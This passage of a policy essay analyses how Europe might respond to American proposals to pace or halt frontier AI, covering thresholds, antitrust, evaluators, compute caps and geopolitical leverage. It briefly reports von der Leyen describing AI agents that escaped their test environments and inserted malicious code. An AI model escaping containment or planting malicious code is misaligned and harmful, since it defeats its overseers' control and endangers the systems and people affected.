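Much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. Suppose, hypothetically, that a rule made every developer of advanced models spend €50 million a year on testing, legal work and security. A company with €50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while one with €500 million would spend 10 percent. The larger company might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams.

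Amodei's answer is to exempt smaller companies. In the same August exchange, he said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited SB 53, a California AI law that Anthropic supported, which he says exempts companies below $500 million. He also wants government testing to be stricter for frontier models than for others. In the example above, exempting the smaller company would reverse the effect, since only the larger one would pay the €50 million.

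The dispute is largely about where to set the threshold. Brooks warned that a gap between large laboratories and new entrants based on "arbitrary thresholds will chill open innovation at or near the frontier". A developer that faces heavy duties once its model crosses a threshold has a reason to stop just below it. Black Forest Labs itself makes image models, which take far less compute to train than the largest language models, so a high threshold would probably not apply to it.

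Mistral has more reason to worry, because it first passed Anthropic's recommended threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2024. A rule at that level would probably cover Mistral's flagship along with the American models, unless a revenue-based exemption also applied. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise to leave alone those who are catching up, although such a rule may impose lighter duties than a limit on speed.

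A threshold that moved with the best models would spare Mistral for longer. If a rule covered every model less than six months behind the leader, Mistral Medium 3 would have been exempt, because it was at least six months behind when it came out. A successor only five months behind would face the same limits as the leaders. That is much better for Mistral than a fixed threshold that it crossed two years ago. But it would make overtaking the leaders harder than following them, and Lescure's complaint was about who stays in first place.

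### The antitrust waiver

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to offer customers less than they otherwise would. An agreement to improve AI models more slowly looks a lot like that. Amodei therefore wrote that it would help if the American government mediated talks between the companies, or at least enabled them.

The companies had this problem long before September. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes worries inside the leading laboratories that working with competitors could attract antitrust scrutiny, and quotes Anthropic's request for guidance on what kinds of safety coordination the law permits. An article in Lawfare argues that the uncertainty discourages cooperation, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. One market-leading company has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near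 the frontier verifiably did so too. A competition lawyer might see such a statement as an invitation to collude, even though it is reassuring to someone worried about safety.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of a paid subscription. They say the coordination began with the staff letter of July and mostly took place on 12 September, when the four executives published their views. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

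The plaintiffs accept that any one company may slow down by itself for safety, and that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down. They would have to prove that executives who praised the same essay in public had made an agreement, which seems difficult. If they won, though, the companies would have to slow down individually or wait for a government to tell them to. The lawsuit could therefore make any American slowdown more likely to be led by government.

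A slowdown by American companies would affect a European competitor differently from an American subscriber. When leading firms agree to hold back, their customers lose, but a smaller firm outside the agreement usually gains because it can keep up more easily. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to release a new model once a year and Mistral stayed out, Mistral could release as many as it liked. A waiver that covered only the pace of the American companies would not raise Mistral's costs.

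Kersting objects to what else the companies might decide if they were exempt from competition law. If a handful of them define what counts as dangerous, choose the inspectors and get such an exemption, he said, "that is no longer genuine regulation". Governments that need a standard might then adopt the one the companies had already written and apply it to Mistral, which had no say in it.

Altman had already proposed something that could work this way. Axios reports that he wants an American-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets to enforce compliance. The suspension of Fable 5 in June had probably shown most European governments how access to models can serve as pressure. Altman's proposal would intrude on European sovereignty much more than Amodei's, and it deserved more of the September criticism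 than it got.

A waiver could be much narrower than the one Kersting fears, perhaps covering only the timing of training and the reporting of incidents, with officials present. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but even they propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

EU competition law covers agreements that restrict competition within the EU, wherever the companies are based. The Commission could therefore investigate the agreement even if the American government granted a waiver.

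### Evaluators whom the companies choose

Karpf thinks Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors fails because banks admit supervisors only when the government makes them, and because supervisors' findings can lead to large fines. Anthropic admits evaluators voluntarily.

Karpf also worries about how the evaluators would be paid. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that the money to match those salaries would come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic, and that evaluators paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking. He thinks the arrangement would look less like bank supervision than like Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after the firm had approved its accounts.

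Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the evaluation group Amodei gives as an example, is too small and not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's October assessment partly supports this, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions. That is more than outsiders had before, and probably more than they would get from a company that only wanted the appearance of oversight.

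The legal requirement that Amodei wants for other frontier companies could provide the force that Karpf says is missing, but it would still have to specify who can appoint and dismiss the evaluators. Kersting's charge of capture would hold if the companies had these powers, but most of it would no longer apply if a public body had them.

Mistral also has a commercial interest in who appoints the evaluators. Embedded evaluators would see how it trains its models, including the data it keeps secret. It would have much more reason to refuse a team from an organisation that worked closely with Anthropic than one that a European authority had chosen and bound to secrecy.

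### Catching up first

Germany's digital ministry said that stopping AI development was unrealistic, given Europe's need for digital sovereignty. The ministry was answering a stronger proposal than Amodei's, so its reply is better evidence of how Berlin would respond to an actual halt than most of what other Europeans said that week.

Abbou said that European firms "first need to catch up on our technological backlog" and that the debate is irrelevant to them. But if they are that far behind, a slowdown limited to the leaders would do them very little harm. His argument is a reason not to apply the limits to European companies, but it gives those companies no reason to oppose limits on American ones. It also conflicts with the fear about thresholds, which assumes that at least one European company is close enough to the frontier for the rules to apply to it.

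Another problem with insisting that Europe catch up first is that nobody knows when that would happen. If Europe refuses to discuss restraint until then, it may never discuss it.

How much this matters depends on how soon the danger comes. If Amodei's fear of a dangerous swarm within 6 to 12 months is justified, Europe has no time to catch up first. If serious danger is ten or fifteen years away, catching up before slowing down, as Abbou proposes, makes sense, and a Europe with its own frontier companies would have more influence over any later agreement. Abbou's remarks to Reuters were about competitiveness, and he did not say how soon he expects AI to become dangerous.

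### Von der Leyen's endorsement

On 16 September, the day Auphan spoke and Lescure's comments appeared, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gave her State of the Union speech in Strasbourg. She told the European Parliament that she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). "Pace the frontier" was Amodei's phrase from four days earlier.

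Von der Leyen rested much of her case on the chief executives of AI companies. She argued that they were saying it was time to slow down on models that improve themselves, and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too". This is a weak argument to put to people who distrust those executives. The executives weren't unanimous either. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had written the day before her speech that competition already gives companies an incentive to build safely.

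Von der Leyen gave better grounds elsewhere in the speech. She described agents that had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code, and she warned of hacking on a scale "we never thought possible". European governments can judge such incidents for themselves, whatever they think of Amodei.

Her support for pacing also fits her view that Europe can get the most value from AI without developing the frontier technology, a view Arthur Mensch attacked in his October essay. If Europe's gains come mainly from using AI in factories and hospitals, a slowdown at the frontier would hurt it less than it would hurt a company trying to get there. Soares and Jahangir call her position a major shift from 2025, when the same annual speech described European AI as essential to Europe's future independence. Lescure, whose country is home to Mistral, had more reason to think about the race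 to the frontier.

The speech left open what the Commission would do beyond supporting the companies' efforts. Stanciuc points out that the Commission already has enforcement powers over the same models under the AI Act. Von der Leyen called the act a crucial piece of the guardrails and promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning. That work could eventually give Europe evaluators that the American companies did not choose.

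Supporters of stricter rules wanted her to go further. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed her directness about the risks but wanted clear red lines. He also wanted to know what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system would stay under human control. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails while the Commission was working with the technology industry to loosen the EU's digital rules.

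Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric copied "almost wholesale". Nicole Lemke of the research group interface saw the invitation to the laboratories as a sign that Europe wants a part in governing frontier AI. She warned that it can't do this without expertise, because the ability to evaluate AI systems grows along with the ability to build them. Her warning is awkward for von der Leyen's position, because if Europe leaves frontier development to others, it may have to rely on their judgment of what is dangerous.

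Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were also divided, with sceptics noting that most of the leading developers are based outside Europe. That limits what the EU can order, but it still has some power over those developers because they sell their models there.

Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting with the laboratories and named no companies. Soares and Jahangir understood her to mean the leading American ones, although "the main frontier labs" could include Mistral. The meeting, the EU's most concrete promise on pacing, does not appear to have taken place by early December, more than eleven weeks after the speech.

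### European offices of American companies

Some of the European support for a slowdown came from the regional heads of American companies. In *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’*, published in Fortune on 25 September, Forsdick (2026) wrote that European technology leaders had joined the calls to slow down. The article quotes two supporters: Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in Britain, Ireland, northern Europe and Israel, and Samer Abu-Ltaif, Microsoft's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

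White said slowing down was important but would work only if governments regulated it and enforced the rules across countries. She was repeating the position of her employer, Anthropic, where she is an executive, so her remarks are not evidence of European opinion. Abu-Ltaif said companies need regulation to keep innovating responsibly, and worried that different rules in different countries would cause fragmentation. He did not call for a slowdown in his quoted remarks.

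The sceptic in the article was Daniel Hulme, chief AI officer of the British advertising group WPP. He said he did not expect a slowdown because nobody would agree to one. His doubt is practical and has nothing to do with American motives. Even a government that trusted Amodei completely would have to ask whether China and Meta would join.

### The Paris Call and the Dublin summit

European governments took up the subject again on 9 November, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google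 and Meta did not sign.

A company could keep these promises without delaying the training of its next model, so the French government could bring Anthropic and OpenAI into a safety agreement two months after its finance minister had accused the leaders of self-interest. Six countries signed, including Canada, so at most five of the EU's 27 members did. The Call is some evidence that European governments accept testing and warnings more easily than pacing, but the small number of signatories suggests that even testing and warnings had limited appeal, or that France had little time to gather support.

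Four days later the leaders of all 27 countries met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. António Costa, who chairs their meetings as European Council president, had written in his invitation that they needed a dedicated discussion of AI's opportunities and its effect on Europe's economies. Stanciuc described an agenda that put competitiveness first and covered money, red tape and guardrails, with the stalled gigafactories as the most embarrassing example.

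The leaders heard from two outsiders, Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton. Mensch's company had accused the Americans of using the moment to consolidate their position. Hinton is a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI and who is now the most prominent person warning about it. Amodei and Altman, who had briefed the UN Security Council in September, did not brief the leaders. Hinton does not run an AI company, so his case for caution was harder to dismiss as self-serving than theirs would have been. Mensch argued for building and would profit if Europe accepted his argument.

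Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed how to build up the industry while making sure that companies develop the technology responsibly. A decision on pacing was unlikely that day, since the Irish presidency's notice of the meeting, *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*, describes the informal format as a way to support open political discussion. The leaders also had to divide their attention between AI and Ukraine, after American envoys flew in to meet President Zelenskiy.

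The meeting came during a month of events devoted mainly to getting Europeans to use more AI. The Irish presidency's *International AI Summit*, a separate gathering of ministers, executives and investors, opened the month in Dublin on 14 October, and the Commission's Apply AI Summit was due to close it in Brussels on 17 November.

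## The argument that a halt would let Europe catch up

Roland Lescure complained in September that the leaders wanted everyone behind them to slow down. A halt might do the reverse. If Anthropic and OpenAI had to stop while Mistral could carry on, Mistral would gain on them with every model it trained. Europeans who hope for this have to believe four things:

1. The leading companies stop making more capable models.
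2. European developers may keep improving theirs until they reach the same limit.
3. More of the value of AI comes from using it well, and Europe has the industries to do so.
4. Without a halt, the race would leave Europe worse off.

For Europe to catch up at building models, the leaders would have to stop while the followers continued. Europe could catch up at using AI even if Mistral never caught up with the leading developers, because a carmaker in Stuttgart can profit from a halt regardless of who trained the model it uses.

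### Whether the leaders would stop

They haven't stopped so far. METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR thinks much of the acceleration comes from help from AI itself. It studied the company from mid-August to late October, and Amodei published his call to slow down in the middle of that period.

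METR was comparing 2026 with 2025, and Anthropic announced its waiting period and delayed training run only at the end of November, so the finding doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored its own advice. But Amodei had promised only a slower pace, and wrote that progress "will still seem fast". A follower that can catch up only if the leaders stop therefore needs a binding halt, and nobody has imposed one.

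### How far Mistral could go

Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits on pretraining loss, which Kaplan also discusses. These limits would let a follower advance while the leader waited. If OpenAI stopped at a limit until it reached a milestone in monitoring its models, Mistral could train up to the same level, and it would get another chance at the next limit. But OpenAI might reach the milestone before Mistral reached the limit, and Mistral would also have to reach the milestone before going further.

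The level of a training cap would determine how much more compute Mistral could use. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow about five times the compute used to train its current flagship, ML4. A run of that size would take ten months on the 3,800 chips that trained ML4 in two months, or about two months on the 18,000 chips planned for the start of Mistral's computing service with Nvidia. Mistral could reach the cap within a year, and how close it then came to Anthropic would depend on its methods.

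A cap of 10^24 would forbid Mistral even to repeat ML4. It could improve on its existing models only by getting much more out of each operation, which developers do manage every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure how much. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and related capability to training compute with this equation:

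capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimates of k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because the models within each generation differed in size but shared the same methods. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

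Training a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need to take a hundredth of that compute to fit under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, this reduction takes ln(100)/ln(6), or about 2.6 years. At that rate, if a halt began in January 2027, Mistral could legally train an equivalent model by the summer of 2029.

The table shows the same calculation for other rates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold a year. Ho and colleagues get ninefold when they look only at the models with the best methods. The top of their range is fiftyfold.

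| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to get from 10^26 to 10^24 | Time to get from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| Ninefold | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| Fiftyfold | 1.2 years | 7 months |

Cheaper chips would not shorten these times, because the cap limits the number of operations regardless of their price. The price of a given amount of computing falls by roughly a quarter each year, which helps Mistral pay for a run but does not change how much computing the cap allows.

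During those 2.6 years the best American models would stay at their current level, assuming the halt exempted them, and Mistral would get closer to matching them every year. Afterwards everyone could legally train models better than today's best. The American companies would do so too, and might well pull ahead again.

By then the halt would also have stopped working. Europe could catch up through better methods only if the halt became less effective over time, which is why Scher and colleagues want to ban research into better methods as well as cap compute. Under their ban, b would stop rising. A new model trained at the cap would stay 0.77 units (0.168 × ln 100) behind an exempt model trained with 10^26 FLOP, even if both developers had equally good methods. For comparison, Ho and colleagues put the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 at 0.56 units.

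So people who want a halt for safety and Europeans who want one to catch up would disagree about the halt's most important rule after the cap.

### Why 2.6 years may be wrong

The estimate is uncertain even without a cap. Ho and colleagues found yearly improvements ranging from none to fiftyfold across the three generations of Llama models. They also assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one, and they say they lack the data to test this.

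Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some of the most important methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. They trained transformers and compared them with the design that transformers replaced. The older design needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The researchers calculate that it would have needed about 77 times as much at the scale of the largest models of 2017.

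Earlier research estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues could find a gain of less than a hundredfold over the same period. Mistral would need a hundredfold gain to cut the computation required from 10^26 to 10^24 operations, which would take at least 11 years at the pace found for small runs.

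They suggest that growth in compute explains much of what looked like steady progress in methods. The compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year, and developers gained more from the same discoveries as their training runs got larger. A cap would end that growth.

Eleven years is probably too pessimistic. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, while ML4 has about a trillion, and the experiments used far less compute than a run of 10^24 FLOP. They also covered only the first stage of training, so their results leave out the gains from practising tasks such as writing code. The true figure may well lie between 2.6 and 11 years, and that range is too wide for a government to base a strategy on either end.

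The American companies are also better placed to discover better methods, because they have far more chips for experiments and the strongest existing models to help with the research. If AI makes methods improve faster than sixfold a year, as METR's finding about Anthropic suggests it might, the improvements will probably appear first in San Francisco. Mistral would then have to learn of them from publications or new employees, or work them out itself.

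### Slowing the leader or slowing everyone

Pacing raises the simpler question of whether the rule slows the follower too. Suppose, in an invented example, that the leader is 28 points ahead on a capability index and both developers have been gaining 14 points a year. A new rule then cuts the leader's gain to 7 points a year.

If the follower keeps gaining 14 points a year while the leader gains 7, it closes the 28-point gap in four years. If the rule also cuts the follower to 7, the gap doesn't change.

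A follower might also slow down without any rule, because it learns by reading the leader's papers, hiring its former staff and studying its products, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. In the last column, the follower gains the same 7 points as the leader each year plus a quarter of the remaining gap.

| Years after the rule starts | Gap if only the leader slows | Gap if both slow equally | Gap if the follower learns from the leader |
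|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 1 | 21 | 28 | 21 |
| 2 | 14 | 28 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 28 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 28 | 9 |

The follower does equally well in the first year whether it learns from the leader or continues at its own pace, so Europe could not judge from early success whether it would catch up completely.

Slowing both developers equally would keep the gap in points constant but lengthen the European developer's delay. A developer 28 points behind needs two years to reach the leader's present level at 14 points a year, and four years at 7 points a year. Amodei has said he would rather not constrain developers that are catching up, and whether Mistral gains from pacing depends largely on whether the law also leaves them unconstrained.

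Europe might catch up without a halt. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that developers with small budgets will come close to matching the best models, because each further increase in compute improves a model by less. It concludes that even a company whose budget grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage in capability. If the paper is right, Mistral mainly has to stay in business until then.

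Their argument is about training, but a company also needs chips to run its models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the same reasoning to inference, where extra compute on a single task also brings diminishing returns after a point. But a company with more chips can do more tasks. Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI compute and America has 75 to 80 percent, so Europe could have models just as good and still get much less work out of them.

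### Whether Europe would gain from using AI

Some economic arguments support the hope that value will move from building AI to using it. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, points out that the producers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the benefit. Competition between AI companies selling similar models may also push prices down. AI needs factories, workers and data to produce anything, and most of these are outside the United States. The essay concludes that much of the gain could go to other countries if they have access to the models, and advises middle powers not to build their own frontier AI.

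A halt could help Europe in particular by giving slow institutions time. A hospital that needs two years to approve a new system stays two years behind as long as the models keep changing. If they stop changing, it catches up with an American hospital that approved the same system in six months. A halt would also give time to a machine-tool maker that has decades of records on how its machines fail but no software team to use them. This seems to me a better reason for Europeans to like a halt than any help it might give Mistral.

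The main objection is that American companies could win at applications too. Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, gives the example of the start-up Lovable in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*. Lovable lets people create software by describing it. It builds on Anthropic's models and runs mostly on Google's cloud, and both suppliers want to enter its market. Amazon, whose cloud many European manufacturers use, is moving into industrial AI and robotics.

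A halt could make this competition harder for European start-ups. With no larger model to train, Anthropic and Google would have engineers and money to spare for products, which they would sell to the same hospitals and law firms. They could also charge a European rival for the model while using it themselves at cost. Europe is better placed where a newcomer needs a factory, a certified medical device or a long relationship with customers than where it needs only software.

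### *Europe 2031* and the race without a halt

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), the best-known account of what the race might do to Europe, is a story about a young European Commission official who watches Europe fall behind because it invests too little and too late. It came out on 11 June, the day before Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners.

In the story, Germany and France propose in 2027 that critical public services use only European AI. Criminals obtain a powerful open model, and the organisations that end up paying ransoms are those that had already switched to weaker European systems. In 2029 the United States rations frontier AI by country and puts most of Europe in the second tier, which halves the compute those countries get from American cloud companies. A year later the leading American AI company is buying up struggling European carmakers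 for their floor space and industrial data. In 2031 Washington demands control of ASML.

*Europe 2031* is not meant as a prediction, and it says that the exact dates are not the point. The June order made the scenario look prescient, since it restricted foreigners' access three years before the rationing in the story. But Washington lifted the order after 18 days. The order shows how easily the United States can cut Europe off, but it is weaker evidence about whether the United States would ration Europe's access for years.

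The paper calls for investment and does not propose a halt. It recommends building tens of gigawatts of computing capacity in Europe, partly with American companies, along with forming a coalition of middle powers and supporting robotics and industrial AI. It says Europe probably can no longer compete in language models. Kaltheuner says the paper's target of about 15 percent of the world's compute by 2031 would add as much electricity demand as all of Germany had in 2024.

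A halt would prevent only some of the events in the story. If it bound every developer, nobody would train the new open model behind the ransomware wave. But Washington could still ration access to existing models, and an American company with a large income could still buy a failing carmaker.

Caudron called for Europe to leave the frontier AI race in a reply to *Europe 2031*. He agrees that Europe can't win, but thinks the proposed data centres, full of American chips and models, would increase the dependence they are supposed to end. He compares a frontier model to a Ferrari, which is no help to someone planning public transport in Paris. He says last year's model, which impressed people at the time, will still do for most tasks.

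This argument is more persuasive for translating a letter than for defending a power grid, where the attacker may have this year's model. Caudron also argues that no superpower could use AI to dominate the others without bringing down the world order and itself. But the June order put pressure on every foreign customer of two models without causing such a collapse. Europe could suffer a good deal from measures milder than those he has in mind.

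If Caudron is right, a halt matters much less to Europe than either side of this debate assumes, because European companies would lose little either by staying with today's models or by letting the Americans race on without them. If *Europe 2031* is right, each year of the race does Europe lasting damage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the same split among governments, some of which may see a contest that one country wins outright while others see an ordinary technological competition. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* is closer to the first view and warns that Europe and Japan risk "falling irretrievably behind".

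Kaltheuner says the story is true only if models keep improving, the best one stays well ahead of its rivals, and most of the economic value arises at the frontier, all within a few years. She thinks each condition is possible but not certain.

The same halt can therefore be a gain or a loss for Europe, depending on what would have happened without it. In the invented example, four years without a halt might have widened the gap from 28 points to 84, because the leader had doubled its speed to 28 points a year while Europe stayed at 14. The gap might also have stayed at 28, or Europe might have closed it.

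| Gap after four years without a halt | Effect of a halt that freezes everyone | Effect of a halt that lets Europe reach the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 84 points | Europe is 56 points closer | Europe is 84 points closer |
| 28 points | No difference | Europe is 28 points closer |
| None | Europe is 28 points further behind | No difference |

People who say that a halt would lock in Europe's inferiority usually assume that Europe would otherwise narrow the gap with the leaders, while people who say it would rescue Europe assume that the gap would otherwise widen. METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up and the delays to the gigafactories make a widening gap more likely at present. In that case, even a halt that froze everyone might leave Europe closer to the leaders than it would otherwise have been.

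### Why a country that can't win might want a halt

Europe could also favour a halt even if it had no hope of catching up. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025) expect a race between superpowers to build superintelligence to end in one of three ways: one country gains a decisive advantage over all the others, humanity loses control of the AI, or a country that is losing starts a war to stop the race.

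Middle powers have little chance of winning such a race, and their obvious alternative is to side with a superpower. Amadori and colleagues call this the "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if the superpower wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a devastating war. If each of these had an independent 80 percent chance, all three would happen only about half the time. Even then, the vassal could not resist whatever the superpower decided. Amadori and colleagues therefore want middle powers to band together to stop anyone, including the United States, from building superintelligence.

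*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a game-theory model. In the model, two superpowers, a leader and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. Whether a pause makes sense for them depends on how bad they think the catastrophe would be, how much the winner gains, how far ahead the leader is and how sure they are that superintelligence is possible.

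Europe isn't a player in this model, but it is easy to add as a bystander. A country that can't win gets the loser's share whether the superpowers race or pause. For that country, the race adds only the 15 percent risk of catastrophe, so it should want both superpowers to pause even if it thinks the catastrophe would be fairly mild. The leader would give up a likely victory by pausing, so it would have to expect a much worse catastrophe to want a pause.

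This leaves out what bystanders lose by waiting. They also benefit from new medicines and cheaper software, which a pause would delay in Lisbon as much as in Boston. A government that thinks the risk is far below 15 percent could reasonably prefer to have these benefits sooner. Two of the seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though readers can check the logic themselves.

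Amadori and colleagues warn that middle powers would lose diplomatic influence if companies from the superpowers automated large parts of the middle powers' economies, even if AI stopped improving before it could automate AI research. A halt would deliberately stop AI at about that point. It could spare Europe the worst outcomes of the race but still leave American companies running much of its economy with today's models.

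Anton Leicht, whose advice helped shape the *Europe 2031* story, criticises the plan to have middle powers force a halt. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he writes that he sees no way the American government would let another country dictate its AI policy. He credits a paper from the organisations Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest about what forcing a halt would take, including threats to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. If he is right, Europe would have to wait for the American government to want a halt, even if Europe has good reasons to want one itself.

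### People, money and the restart

Washington is unlikely to want a halt that lets others catch up. Roussel and colleagues call it Subversion when the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. Washington would see European catch-up in the same way, except that the laggard it worries about is China. Any rule that let Mistral advance to the halt's limit would probably let Chinese developers do so too, and they are closer to it. Europe might then be nominally level with the Americans but face two strong competitors instead of one.

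American supporters of restraint expect the United States to stay ahead. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei responds to worries about China by saying the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. If a follower closed that lead, the same argument would be a reason to resume development.

A halt would not by itself move people and money to Europe. An investor who can no longer bet on a more capable model might back a company that sells AI to hospitals, but she has no reason to choose one in Paris over one in California. *Europe 2031* reports that colleagues in the United States ask its authors why they don't move to California while they still can. A halt would weaken one of California's attractions, the chance to work on the most capable models. The higher salaries and larger investors would remain, at least while existing models brought in enough money to support them.

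The restart may be the most serious problem for Europe. If a halt ended and everyone were allowed to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, a European gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 40,000 of the newer chips used to train ML4, would need about nine and a half months. An American site with a million H100-equivalents would need 29 days, and its owner could spend the rest of the year using the new model to improve the next one. Europe might lose most of the gain from years of catching up within a year.

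A longer halt would do more to help Europe catch up, but short halts seem politically easiest. A two-year halt from January 2027 would end only months after the first gigafactories were due to open, so Europe would restart with hardly more than it has now. After twenty years, today's chips would be scrap and most of today's researchers would have moved on to other work, so the American head start would count for much less.

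*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) recommends spreading data centres and chip supply across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. It argues that some agreements to share power are possible only before AI starts to speed up research dramatically, because a country with a decisive lead has little reason to share it. This means Europe should settle how a halt would end before one begins.

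## What Europe could ask for and what it could withhold

Europe can bargain over how a halt begins and ends only if the United States needs something from Europe, and for some kinds of restraint it needs nothing. American companies can slow down, and Congress can stop them, without Europe's agreement. Even a treaty between Washington and Beijing could work for a while without Europe, because European developers are behind. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap at 6 to 12 months, so a European developer that ignored the treaty would first have to catch up to a level of danger that already existed elsewhere.

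European consent becomes more valuable the longer a halt lasts. The United States can refuse to sell Europe more chips, but it can't take back those already there. At 40 percent of its peak speed, the German supercomputer JUPITER could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 12 days and one of 10^26 FLOP in about four months. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors could not check what JUPITER was doing unless Germany let them in. If France had not joined the halt, researchers who wanted to keep working on forbidden models could move from San Francisco to Paris.

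Europe could also appeal to legitimacy. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, writes that countries expected to comply with rules must have had a part in shaping them. He was criticising Amodei's June plan for a coalition of democracies, which would leave out most developing countries, so his argument supports a seat for Brazil at least as much as one for the EU. He cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of an agreement designed for rivals as well as friends. But nearly every state joined that treaty even though it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to every other member, so governments will apparently accept unequal rules if they get enough in return.

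### ASML and the Dutch licence

Europe's best-known means of pressure is ASML, the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines used to print the most advanced chips. Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to build their own and failed. The laser system alone has 457,329 parts, according to Negele and colleagues. If ASML stopped delivering machines, TSMC would soon be unable to expand its production of Nvidia's chips. If ASML also stopped maintaining the machines it had already sold, existing production would suffer.

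Washington would have good reason to doubt such a threat. ASML's laser division and many of its staff are American, and US export rules cover foreign products made with American technology. Europe also relies on the United States for defence, cloud services and energy, which Negele and colleagues say creates a kind of mutual deterrence. The gigafactories need the same chips, so Europe would also be cutting its own supply. Using ASML against China would be easier, but China could retaliate economically and would have another reason to develop its own machines.

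Export licences are mainly a national matter in the EU, so the European Commission can't offer or withhold ASML's machines unless the Dutch government agrees.

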